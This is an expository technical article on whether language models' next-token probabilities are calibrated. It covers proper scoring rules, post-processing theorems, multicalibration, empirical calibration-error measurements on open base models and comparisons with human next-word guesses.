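A model predicts a yes/no outcome from a number $x$. Half of the cases are "no", with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half are "yes", with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. So the true probability of "yes" is 0% when $x$ is below −1, 50% when it is between −1 and 1, and 100% when it is above 1.

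Logistic regression, a softmax with two outcomes and a logit of $wx + b$, can only produce an S-shaped curve. With $w = b = 0$, it always forecasts 50%, which is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.693. The curve with the lowest loss has $b = 0$ and $w$ of about 1.45. Its loss is 0.424, against 0.347 for the true probabilities, but it is badly calibrated. Only half of the cases it gives 80% are "yes", because their $x$ is always between −1 and 1, while all of the cases it gives 85% are "yes".

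Training on log loss would move the model from the calibrated forecast to the miscalibrated one, because the S-curve removes 0.347 nats of grouping loss and adds only about 0.08 nats of calibration loss. Błasiok's team points out that the user guide of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, says logistic regression returns well-calibrated predictions by default because it directly optimises log loss, but this is not true in general.

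### What a zero gradient guarantees

A model at a minimum does satisfy some conditions, because the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter is zero there. In the last layer of a language model, the logit of token $x$ is

$$z_x = w_x \cdot h(c) + b_x$$

where $h(c)$ is the vector that the network computes from the context (its entries are called features), $w_x$ is the vector stored for the token (the output weights), and $b_x$ is an optional constant, the output bias. The slope of the loss with respect to $z_x$ is the prediction error $e_x$, which is $q(x) - 1$ if $x$ occurs and $q(x)$ if it doesn't. The chain rule then gives one condition for each parameter.

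**Output biases.** Raising $b_x$ raises the logit of $x$ equally in all contexts, so if the loss has zero slope in $b_x$, then $\mathbb{E}[e_x] = 0$. The mean predicted probability of each token then equals its frequency. A model that ignores the context and always predicts these frequencies also meets this condition.

For the output weights, the condition is $\mathbb{E}[e_x h_j] = 0$ for every token $x$ and every feature $j$. If the mean error is also zero, the errors are uncorrelated with the features. For instance, if a feature is 1 in French text and 0 elsewhere, "the" must get the right average probability within French text. The model can have many such features, so this condition is much stronger than the one on biases.

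**A scale on the logits.** Multiplying all logits by one number $\beta$ makes every forecast sharper if $\beta$ is above 1 and flatter if it is below. Temperature scaling, a common form of post-processing, fits $\beta$ on held-out data (the temperature is $1/\beta$). The slope of the loss at $\beta = 1$ is $\mathbb{E}[\sum_x e_x z_x]$. If it is zero, the best temperature is 1, because the log loss is convex in $\beta$. Berta and colleagues note that for neural networks, temperature scaling is the same as rescaling the last layer. The slope is therefore the sum of that layer's weights and biases, each multiplied by its own gradient. When those gradients are zero, the slope is too, so the model can't be uniformly overconfident.

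Language models of this type all have output weights, but some, such as Meta's Llama models, have no output biases. Without biases, the mean prediction for a token is guaranteed to match its frequency only if some weighted sum of the features has the same nonzero value in every context and so can act as a bias. Some models also use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. A zero slope for a shared vector then means only that the slopes from its two uses cancel. The temperature condition usually still holds, because many networks multiply the features by learned scales just before the output layer.

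In practice, these conditions hold approximately at best. Developers stop training before the slope is exactly zero, and they often add a penalty on large weights, which shifts the point where training settles.

Even if these conditions held exactly, they wouldn't imply calibration. The S-curve above satisfies all of them. Its mean forecast is 50%, which is the frequency of "yes", its errors are uncorrelated with $x$, and its best temperature is 1. But it gives too much probability to "yes" when $x$ is between 0 and 1 and too little when $x$ is above 1, and these errors cancel in the averages.

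For yes/no outcomes, let $f$ be the forecast and let $y$ be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Calibration means that the error averages to zero at every level of the forecast, or equivalently that

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\,\eta(f)] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } \eta$$

The bias condition takes $\eta$ to be constant, and the scale condition takes $\eta(f)$ to be the logit. So a zero gradient in these two parameters gives the condition for only two of the infinitely many functions $\eta$. The output weights add conditions that depend on the features instead of the forecast, and these help with calibration only to the extent that functions of the forecast can be written as weighted sums of the features.

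### When no post-processing helps

The counterexample suggests what to require instead. The S-curve is at the lowest loss for its architecture, but anyone could lower its loss further by changing all forecasts between 19% and 81% to 50%. Błasiok's team starts from this observation and proves that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing function $\kappa$ lowers its expected loss:

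$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f)] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

A predictor is calibrated exactly when no rule that maps its forecasts to other numbers would lower its expected loss. If it is calibrated, "yes" happens in 70% of the cases where it forecasts 70%. Because the loss is proper, no other number has a lower expected loss in those cases, and the same goes for every other forecast. If it isn't calibrated, "yes" happens in, say, 50% of the cases where it forecasts 80%. Replacing 80% with 50% in those cases lowers the expected loss, because the loss is strictly proper.

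This argument holds however far the loss is from its minimum. A model can lack almost all relevant knowledge and still be calibrated, as long as someone who sees only its forecasts can't improve them.

"Every function" includes some very strange ones. Suppose a model gives an event a 49% chance in one context and 51% in another, the two contexts are equally common, and the event never happens in the first and always happens in the second. By the strict definition, this model is badly miscalibrated, and a function that maps 49% to 0 and 51% to 1 would lower its loss a lot. But changing both predictions to 50% would make it perfectly calibrated, so it is only one percentage point away from calibration. It also seems unreasonable to expect a neural network to contain such a jump. For real networks, we need a version of the theorem that tolerates small deviations.

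Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth functions, meaning functions whose output never changes by more than the input does (the technical term is 1-Lipschitz). They define two quantities. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\,\eta(f)]$ over all smooth functions $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1. It is 0 for a perfectly calibrated predictor and about 0.005 for the model with 49% and 51%. The *post-processing gap* is the amount by which the loss falls if we replace $f$ by $f + \eta(f)$ with the best smooth $\eta$. For squared loss, the two are related by

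$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{gap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}$$

To prove the left side, take any allowed $\eta$ and let $\beta$ be its average product with the error, $\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\,\eta(f)]$. Shift every forecast by $\beta\,\eta(f)$. Expanding the square shows that the expected loss changes by $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(f)^2]$. Because $|\eta| \le 1$, this is a reduction of at least $\beta^2$. If a shifted forecast falls below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest allowed value can only lower the loss. For the right side, the same expansion shows that no allowed shift can reduce the loss by more than twice the smooth calibration error.

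A model that always gives a 60% probability to an event that happens half the time has a smooth calibration error of 0.1 and a gap of 0.01, so the left side can't be improved.

Log loss needs one change. Suppose the true probabilities in two equally common contexts are 10% and 90%, and the model gives almost 0 and almost 1. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but its log loss can be arbitrarily high, and so can the gain from post-processing. The fix is to post-process the logit $t = \ln\frac{f}{1-f}$ instead of the probability. The adjustment must again be smooth, and it can move the logit by at most 4 in either direction. Błasiok's team then shows that

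$$2\,\text{smCE}_t^2 \le \text{gap}_t \le 4\,\text{smCE}_t$$

where the subscript marks quantities defined on logits. The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than $\text{smCE}_t$. So if no smooth adjustment of the logits lowers the log loss by more than 0.001 nats, the smooth calibration error is at most √0.0005, or 0.022. This holds whether the model's excess loss is 0.05 nats or 5.

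In the S-curve example, the best smooth adjustment holds the forecast at 50% for $x$ between about −0.63 and 0.63 and makes the logit rise twice as fast outside that range. This lowers the loss from 0.424 to 0.382, just over half the way to the 0.347 that an arbitrary function could reach.

The theorem covers only yes/no outcomes, though the researchers who proved it expect it to extend to more. With log loss, it can be applied directly to whether the top token comes next. If a model gives "sofa" 0.9, "mat" 0.07 and "roof" 0.03, and "mat" comes next, the loss of 2.659 is the sum of −ln 0.1, for the next token not being "sofa", and −ln 0.7, for "mat" having 70% of the remaining probability. Changing the top token's probability and rescaling the others in proportion changes only the first, yes/no term. So if no smooth adjustment of this kind lowers a language model's loss by much, its top-token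 probabilities are nearly calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalence for arbitrary groups of outputs, so all wordings of an answer can be treated as one outcome.

### Why large networks might meet the condition

The theorem lets us ask whether a simple adjustment would lower a model's loss instead of asking whether the model is calibrated. This is easier to reason about because training lowers the loss. Błasiok and colleagues give several reasons, some more rigorous than others, to think that such adjustments would lower a large network's loss only a little.

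An informal reason to expect the best models to be well calibrated is that a few extra layers on top of a network can compute any smooth adjustment of its output. If such an adjustment lowered the loss noticeably, developers could add the layers, continue training and get a better model. The developers of the best models work hard to lower the loss, so they have probably already made gains this easy. The argument assumes, among other things, that training would find the best settings for the extra layers. Even then, a developer may not care about a gain of 0.001 nats, which by the numbers above is compatible with a calibration error of about two percentage points.

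Another reason comes from a theorem. Suppose a training method picks the model that minimizes squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity, such as the number of layers. Suppose also that post-processing a model gives another model that the method could have chosen, with complexity at most 1 higher. Then the post-processing gap of the chosen model is at most $\lambda$, because otherwise the post-processed version would have a lower total. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$, or 0.01 if $\lambda$ is 0.0001.

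The theorem is proven, but applying it to neural networks relies on unproven assumptions. Nobody trains language models by explicitly minimising such a sum. Many theorists suspect that gradient descent does something similar implicitly, by favouring simple networks among those that fit the data. If they are right, and if post-processing only slightly increases a network's complexity by whatever measure gradient descent implicitly uses, the result applies to language models too.

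The remaining reason is a conjecture about gradient descent. In a deep enough network, a simple parameter update may turn a function into its post-processed version. If that update lowered the loss, gradient descent would have made it by the end of training. Błasiok's team calls this "informal and speculative". The conjecture would explain why some networks are calibrated even though they are far from the state of the art.

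All of these reasons depend on the network being deep enough to post-process its own output. Logistic regression can't do this, because a smooth function of a logistic curve is usually not another logistic curve. This may be why logistic regression is often miscalibrated.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model is calibrated on each kind of text, because the post-processing depends only on the forecast and the expected loss is an average over all text. A model could be overconfident on legal documents and underconfident on recipes but calibrated overall, so that its forecasts of 70%, for example, come true 70% of the time. No function of the forecast alone would then lower its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues test calibration on specific sets of questions, so they note this issue in a footnote and assume that the theorem's condition holds on each set separately. They consider this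 plausible if the set is a reasonably large part of the training distribution. A network can distinguish recipes from legal documents, so it could in principle adjust its forecasts for each separately, but training would also have to find those adjustments.

### Loss on new text

Everything so far is about the expected loss under the training distribution, but training lowers the loss on the corpus. The two losses differ for a model that has memorised its corpus. Such a model is calibrated on the corpus, and no post-processing would lower its loss there, but it is badly overconfident on new text.

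This is roughly what happens in smaller classifiers that see the same data many times. Berta and colleagues trained image classifiers for 300 passes over data sets such as CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, and found that the two parts of the loss on held-out images reached their lowest points at different times. In the scenario they consider typical of deep learning, the network separates the training examples almost perfectly and its probabilities become extreme. It is then overconfident on new examples, though it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart.

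They recommend stopping training where the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, then fixing the calibration. In most of their image experiments, this gave a lower final loss than stopping at the lowest ordinary loss and applying the same temperature scaling. So the point of lowest held-out loss was a compromise that still included some calibration loss.

Pretraining a language model is different because most of the corpus is new to the model when it comes up. If a passage occurs only once and training goes through the corpus once, the loss on that passage is computed before the model has learned from it, so it measures performance on unseen text. On average, the resulting step lowers the expected loss under the training distribution, and memorising the passage doesn't help in later steps unless something similar comes up again. If the model is systematically overconfident on new text,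 this raises its average loss on new passages, and the training steps tend to reduce the overconfidence.

Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain a reversal in image classifiers. The small networks of the early 2000s were well calibrated, but the larger ones studied in 2017 were not. Developers had trained the larger networks until they fit small data sets exactly, so a low training loss no longer implied a low loss on new images. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses are nearly the same again, and these models are often well calibrated. The explanation fits the pattern, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. In language modelling, the main caveat is that web text contains many duplicates, such as licences and famous quotations. A model can lower its training loss by memorising a passage that occurs thousands of times in the corpus, so the argument for text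 used only once doesn't apply to such passages.

### Rescaling the likely strings

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same kind of reasoning for whole strings, such as documents. They pick a threshold and let $A$ be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above it. (Their threshold is 1 divided by the number of plausible but erroneous strings.) If $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability that the model gives to these strings and $p(A)$ is how often they occur under the training distribution, their measure of miscalibration is

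$$\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

Now multiply the probability of each string in $A$ by a number $s$ and divide all probabilities by $s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)$, so that they add up to 1 again. The expected log loss changes by

$$-p(A) \ln s + \ln\left(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\right)$$

At $s = 1$, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A) - p(A)$, so $\delta$ is the size of the slope. If $\delta$ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. Kalai's team concludes that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining for any type of model flexible enough to approximate such a rescaling.

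Suppose the model generates a string from $A$ 30% of the time, but 40% of real texts are in $A$. Then $\delta$ is 0.1, and the best rescaling, with $s$ of about 1.56, lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per text. If the texts have 1,000 tokens each, that is about 0.00002 nats per token. This seems a weak point in the argument, since training could easily miss a gain this small. Rescaling whole strings is also awkward for a next-token predictor, which would have to change its probabilities from the first token on, depending on how likely the finished text is to be in $A$.

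Anyone with access to the model and the training data can estimate this measure. They count the training texts to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, then compare this with the same count for texts the model generated.

But a small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration because it involves only one threshold. It is like checking a weather forecaster by comparing the average forecast with the frequency of rain over all days with a forecast above 50%. A forecaster would pass if it always rained on the days given 60% and rained on 60% of the days given 100%, with equally many of each. A model can also have a small $\delta$ without having learned anything about language. The uniform distribution gives every plausible string the same probability, which is below the threshold, so $A$ is empty and $\delta$ is zero. Still, a small $\delta$ is enough for Kalai and colleagues'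 lower bound on how often a base model generates errors.

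## How well calibrated are the next-token probabilities of base models?

Theory suggests that large base models should be well calibrated but doesn't guarantee it, so researchers test them on held-out text. They compare the probabilities a model gives at each position with the token that actually occurs. Each position has tens of thousands of probabilities but only one outcome, so researchers first have to choose which probabilities to check.

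### Top token, each token, or all of them

The usual checks use either the top token's probability at each position (top-token calibration) or the probabilities of one token at a time (per-token calibration). *Full-ECE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds pooled calibration, which ignores which token a probability belongs to. Tokens given a probability of 20% should come next 20% of the time, whichever tokens they are.

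A program that generates text draws from the whole distribution, so the probabilities below the top one matter too. Suppose "sofa", "mat" and "roof" have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.01 and 0.29. The model passes the top-token check, but it will write "mat" 1% of the time instead of 20%.

The pooled check can miss errors that cancel across tokens. If a model gives "mat" and "rug" a probability of 20% equally often, but "mat" follows 30% of those times and "rug" 10%, the pooled frequency is still 20%. Only the per-token check would find the errors.

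### Binned calibration error

The usual measure groups predictions into ranges, called bins, as with the 1920 rain forecasts. In each bin, it compares the average stated probability $c_m$ with the share of predictions that came true, $a_m$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $n_m$ in each bin out of $N$ in total:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,|a_m - c_m|$$

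Here is an invented example with 100 top-token predictions.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Top token came next | Observed frequency | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 10 points |
| 55% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 10 points |
| 85% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 5 points |
| 95% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 5 points |

With ten equal-width bins, each row has its own bin and the ECE is 7 points. With five bins, the first two rows share a bin in which the average forecast is 50% and the top token came next 50% of the time. Their errors cancel, and the ECE drops to 3 points although the model hasn't changed. Merging bins can never raise the ECE, because it can cancel errors but not add to them.

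Very narrow bins, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. If every prediction had its own bin, the observed frequency in each bin would be 0% or 100%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% would then be 30 points off in 70% of cases and 70 points off in the rest, for an ECE of 42 points. Even with 20 predictions in a bin, the observed frequency would differ from a perfectly calibrated 70% forecast by about 8 points on average through chance alone. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of predictions and how they were binned.

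The pooled measure, Full-ECE, applies the same idea to each range of probabilities. It adds up the probabilities the model assigned within a range to get the expected number of hits, and compares this with the actual number. For example, a model might give "sofa" 0.9, "mat" 0.07 and "roof" 0.03 in each of 1,000 passages, while the three words actually follow 700, 200 and 100 times. With ten bins, the range that contains 0.9 has 900 expected hits and 700 actual ones, and the range below 0.1 has 100 expected hits and 300 actual ones. The two gaps of 200 add up to 400, and dividing by the 1,000 passages gives a Full-ECE of 0.4, out of a maximum of 2.

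Per-token calibration error is harder to estimate because most tokens are rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the tokens in the vocabulary never occurred and another 41% occurred one to ten times. The measure is also very small for any model with a large vocabulary, because it averages over all tokens while the predicted probabilities at each position add up to 1. With 50,000 tokens, even a terrible model can't score above 0.00004.

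They computed both measures for two models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, using seven bin counts from 5 to 500. The standard deviation across bin counts was about 8% of the mean for the pooled measure and 41% to 45% for the per-token one. The pooled calibration error also fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, a Chinese open model.

A stable measure can still miss errors. With ten equal-width bins, nearly every token in the vocabulary falls in the lowest bin, below 10%, at any given position. A token with a probability of 5% and one with a probability of 0.001% share that bin, where their errors can cancel. Bins spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale would separate them. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) used such bins on OpenAI's GPT-2 language models from 2019 and found that the models were well calibrated on running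 text, with the larger ones better calibrated.

### Measurements on running text

Measurements of next-token calibration on ordinary text seem to be rare. Much of the testing uses exam questions with a fixed set of answers, as in Huang, Lu and Zeng's *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025). Even so, recent papers often assume that next-token probabilities are calibrated. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), for example, calls pretrained models "somewhat well-calibrated" on next tokens.

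Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) ran the most thorough test of calibration in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They mainly studied how much separately trained models disagree, and needed to know whether the models were calibrated. They tested 45 open base models, from 7 million to 73 billion parameters, on 96 passages of English prose from a web crawl of August 2026. The models are less likely to have seen such recent text in training, although a new page can still quote an old one.

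For 23 of the models, they report the top-token ECE with 15 bins of equal width:

| Model family | Parameters | Top-token ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 0.4 to 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.6 to 1.3 points |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 30 billion | 0.6 to 0.9 points |

These errors are very small. With about 90,000 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of roughly 0.4 points by chance, so the best of these models are hard to distinguish from perfectly calibrated ones on this test.

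Larger models had lower error only up to a point. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an error 0.76 points lower than the 0.5-billion one, with a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.95. The difference between the 14-billion and 72-billion models was 0.07 points and could easily be zero. The 0.25-point difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models with a standard architecture could also easily be zero.

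Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to improve the forecasts by post-processing, which tests calibration without bins. They fitted each correction on some passages and measured the change in log loss on others. One correction changed only the top token's probability and rescaled the rest in proportion. It reduced log loss most for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, by 0.044%, or about 0.001 nats per token. If no other smooth adjustment reduced the loss more, the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues would limit that model's smooth calibration error for the top token to about 2 percentage points. The biggest model had the largest reduction in the Pythia family but the smallest in the Qwen2.5 family.

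Fitting a single temperature for all tokens lowered the loss by at most about 0.04%, so none of the models was noticeably overconfident or underconfident overall. Fitting a separate scale and offset for each token helped more, particularly in small models, but the reduction was always less than 0.34%. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, it was about 0.02%. Part of the gain in the smaller models may come from differences between recent web pages and the models' training text, since an offset can correct for a word that has become more or less common.

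An early version of the correction used a small neural network that took all the stated probabilities as input, and it made the loss on new passages much worse for four of seven Pythia models. With tens of thousands of probabilities per position, 96 passages aren't enough to learn a flexible correction reliably. The gains are therefore lower bounds on the calibration loss, and a better correction might yield larger ones.

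This problem is smaller for models that predict one byte at a time, because their vocabulary has only 256 entries. The team trained a family of these models with up to 170 million parameters and could correct the whole distribution. The correction reduced the loss by less than 1% of the estimated excess loss in every case, and by less than 0.1% for the largest models. If it was close to the best possible correction, more than 99% of the excess was grouping loss. These models are very small by current standards and have a high loss, but they were nearly calibrated even before the correction.

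*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on synthetic text generated from formal grammars and found that their calibration error fell during pretraining.

### Comparing models with people's guesses

A corpus contains only one continuation for almost every context, so we can't tell from it whether the model's forecast for a given context was right. Asking many people to guess the next word gives a distribution. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) compared human guesses from the Provo Corpus with words sampled from GPT-2, ChatGPT and BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. For the corpus, about 40 people guessed the next word at each of 2,687 points in 55 English passages.

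They also tested whether ECE is a sensible measure when people disagree, by counting a prediction as correct if it matched the most common human guess. Suppose 40% of people say "sofa" and no other word is as common. A model that gives "sofa" a probability of 40% exactly matches how often people say it. But its top word always matches the most common guess, so its accuracy is 100%, its stated probability is 40%, and its ECE is 60 points. To get a good score, the model would have to give "sofa" a probability near 100%, which would misrepresent what people say.

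As a control, Ilia and Aziz scored the human distributions. They also split the people in half, estimated a distribution from each half, and used one as an "oracle", a stand-in for the best achievable model.

| Forecaster | ECE, original word | ECE, most common human guess | Mean total variation distance from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All human guesses | 0.14 | 0.60 | – |
| Oracle (half of the people) | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
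| GPT-2 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| BLOOM | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| ChatGPT | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.76 |

When ECE is measured against the most common human guess, the human oracle, which uses half of the human answers to predict the other half, scores worse than any of the models. The oracle does better than the models on total variation distance, which compares the two distributions context by context. Each half has only about 20 answers per context, so chance must account for much of the oracle's distance of 0.42 and some of GPT-2's 0.64. Ilia and Aziz gauged the gap by replacing some of GPT-2's distributions with human ones, and found that they had to replace about 60% of them before the distances looked human. GPT-2 did well where the context left little choice, such as after a verb that calls for a certain preposition, and badly where many words were possible.

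They conclude that the models are poorly calibrated to human uncertainty, and advise against using ECE for language models. The advice is right for ECE against the majority word, but ECE against the original word measures how closely the model's probability for its top word matches how often that word comes next in the text. By that measure GPT-2 was off by only 2 points, while people's guesses were off by 14, partly because 40 answers give only a rough estimate of a probability.

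The two results are also compatible because the distance measures error in each context separately. It therefore includes the errors behind grouping loss, which calibration does not capture.

People's guesses are also not a sample from the training distribution. *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) notes that, compared with statistics of web text, guesses are more concrete, more familiar and more closely related in meaning to the preceding words. One item in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) is "He hated bees and feared encountering a". People answered "hive", "swarm" or "bee". A small Pythia model's third choice was "new", which is a plausible next word in a document, though few people would think of finishing the sentence with it.

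A fine-tuning experiment in *Learning to vary* (Groot, Lacunes and Ilia, 2025) helps to separate the explanations. Ilia and Aziz had suspected that models fail to reproduce human variety because they rarely see several continuations of one context. Groot and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the Provo Corpus. Training on the original passages barely changed its distance from people, from 0.607 to 0.612. Training on all the human guesses reduced it to 0.550, compared with 0.443 for the oracle. Training on only the most common guess for each context reduced it nearly as much, to 0.556. For GPT-2 at least, learning what people guess seems to have mattered more than seeing several continuations.

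Jacobs and Grobol's main result is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it looks. They used 3,085 short sentence beginnings, each with at least 100 human answers. Words given by 75% of people got an average probability of only about 25% from the best-fitting model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. Larger models matched the human ranking of words better. But Jacobs and Grobol group words by the human probability and average the model's forecasts, whereas calibration groups by the forecast and averages the outcomes. Their comparison makes even a calibrated forecaster look too cautious if it has incomplete information. For example, a model that always gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7 is calibrated if "sofa" follows 70% of the time, but its forecast is 0.2 too low where the true probability is 0.9. A gap as large as 50 points probably has other causes too, including the difference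 between how people guess the next word and how they write.

### What the average hides

ECE weights every token position in the test text equally, so common kinds of text determine most of the result. If a model is perfectly calibrated on 95% of positions and 20 points overconfident on the other 5%, its overall ECE is at most 1 point, which would not stand out in the table of Pythia and Qwen results above.

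Errors in different kinds of text can also cancel out, as in the earlier case of legal documents and recipes. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) provides some evidence that this happens. Mikhaylovskiy calculated the temperature at which a model best fits a given text. A value above 1 means the model's forecasts were too sharp for that text, and a value below 1 means they were too flat. He used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on 300 texts from each of nine collections.

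| Collection | Mean best-fitting temperature |
| --- | --- |
| Python code | 0.92 |
| Conversations with AI assistants | 1.01 |
| Poetry | 1.01 |
| Film reviews | 1.02 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.03 |
| Wikipedia articles | 1.06 |
| School maths problems | 1.09 |
| Jokes | 1.10 |
| News items | 1.10 |

If the model gives three tokens 90%, 7% and 3%, a temperature of 1.10 turns the 90% into 87%, and a temperature of 0.92 turns it into 92%. The differences are modest but too large to be noise, since the standard error of each average is below 0.01. A mixture of news and code could have a best temperature near 1 even if the model is overconfident on one and underconfident on the other.

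Mikhaylovskiy attributes the temperatures to the texts themselves, with jokes needing flatter distributions because they are creative and code needing sharper ones. I don't think that follows. A calibrated model already gives flatter forecasts for jokes, so its best temperature is 1 on jokes, as on any other text. The 1.10 measures how miscalibrated this particular model is on jokes. Compression may have contributed, and so may the short length of the jokes and news items, since he fits a temperature to each text and then averages.

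The average also depends on what is in the corpus. Developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and repeat text they consider valuable, and each of these steps changes the training distribution. In the earlier example, "sat" follows "The cat" 75% of the time and "slept" 25%. If removing near-duplicates eliminates two thirds of the "sat" texts, the true probability of "sat" in the filtered corpus is 50%. A model calibrated on that corpus will give "sat" 50%, which is too low for the unfiltered web, where the figure is still 75%. Training on each "slept" text three times instead has the same effect.

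Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that calibration can vary with the training corpus. Some of the models they tested had the same architecture and sizes but different training text, either C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, or Dolma, a mixture of web pages, books and code. On the same recent passages, a separate scale and offset for every token improved the C4 models' scores by 0.8 to 1.2 thousandths of a bit per byte and the Dolma models' by 0.2 to 0.3. Both gains are very small, and the reason for the difference is unclear, since the team had cleaned the test passages in much the same way as C4.

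### Calibration within groups

A stricter requirement is that the model be calibrated within each of many groups of contexts. This is called multicalibration. For a yes/no outcome $y$ and forecast $f$, it means that

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\,\eta(f)\,g(c)] = 0 \quad \text{for every function } \eta \text{ and every group } g$$

where $g(c)$ is 1 if context $c$ belongs to the group and 0 if not. Without $g$, this is the definition of calibration. Groups can overlap, so a context can belong to "French", "legal" and "inside a quotation" at once. The model that always gives "sofa" 0.7 is calibrated, but not within the group of passages that mention a living room.

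Multicalibration comes closer to requiring the true probabilities as more groups are included. If the groups distinguish all contexts with different true probabilities, only the true probabilities satisfy it. Since log loss has its minimum at the true probabilities, a model at the minimum is multicalibrated for any choice of groups. For a model that has not reached the minimum, the post-processing theorem applies to each group separately. For example, a model is calibrated on legal text exactly when no function of its forecasts, applied only to that text, would lower its loss.

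*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, for all but a few network sizes, the network with the lowest squared loss is nearly multicalibrated for every group that a network of a certain size can recognise. This holds even if no network of the size being trained can represent the truth.

The reasoning resembles the earlier proof that a smooth calibration error implies a gain from post-processing. Suppose the best network of some size has an average error of at least 0.05 in the formula above, for some group and some $\eta$ with values between −1 and 1. Adding a part that recognises the group and shifts the forecasts would lower the squared loss by at least 0.05², or 0.0025. This makes the network somewhat larger, so the best network of that larger size must have a loss at least 0.0025 lower. The best network's loss starts at no more than 0.25,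 the squared loss of always forecasting 50%, and can't go below zero. As networks grow, a drop of this size can therefore happen at most 100 times, and at all other steps no group has an error that large.

The theorem covers the best network of each size, which gradient descent may not find, and the paper says that its results don't currently apply to specific training algorithms. It also warns against concluding that minimizing loss is enough to ensure fairness. One would expect a similar result for log loss, which language models use, but the guarantee would still be stronger for large groups. Suppose 1% of tokens belong to some kind of text in which a model gives 80% probability to events that happen 60% of the time. Correcting this would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.105 nats, but the average loss over the corpus by only about 0.001 nats per token. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found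 the same gain for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose developers had left its miscalibration uncorrected.

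## Do calibrated tokens make calibrated texts?

A model that gives every next token its true probability also gives every text its true probability. If a model's next-token probabilities are only calibrated, its probabilities for whole texts can be far off, and the text it generates can drift away from human writing as it gets longer.

### The chain rule

The log loss of a text is the sum of its token losses. The entropy of the training distribution splits in the same way, so the excess loss on whole texts is the sum, over all positions, of the average next-token excess on human contexts. None of these terms can be negative, so the total is zero only if every next-token forecast matches the training distribution in every context that can occur. Log loss is therefore strictly proper for whole texts.

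A model at this minimum also assigns the correct probability to every event defined on a text, such as "the word 'sofa' appears twice" or "the second sentence is a question", because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the texts in which it happens.

A real model may be unable to match the training distribution, even when that distribution is easy to sample from. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily write such sentences by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A next-token predictor has to write the product first and then factor it, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for large numbers. A model of limited size will therefore fail once the numbers are long enough.

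### A calibrated model that gets the texts wrong

Suppose all texts have two tokens. The first is A or B with probability 0.5 each. The second is A with probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. A model gives A a probability of 0.5 for the first token and 0.7 for the second, whatever the first token was.

Both forecasts are calibrated, since the second token is A in 70% of texts. But multiplying them gives the wrong probability for every text:

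| Text | True probability | Model's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| AB | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The true probability that both tokens are the same is 0.70, but the model assigns it 0.50. After A, the forecast for a second A is 0.2 too low, and after B it is 0.2 too high. These errors cancel when we pool all second tokens, but not when we compute the probability that both tokens are the same. The same can happen with any event that depends on several tokens, such as a text giving a certain answer, however it is worded.

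The numbers are those of the napping animals, so the excess loss is again 0.102 nats, all of it grouping loss.

### How errors add up

An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The model then assigns a typical human text of that length a probability about 22,000 times lower than its true probability.

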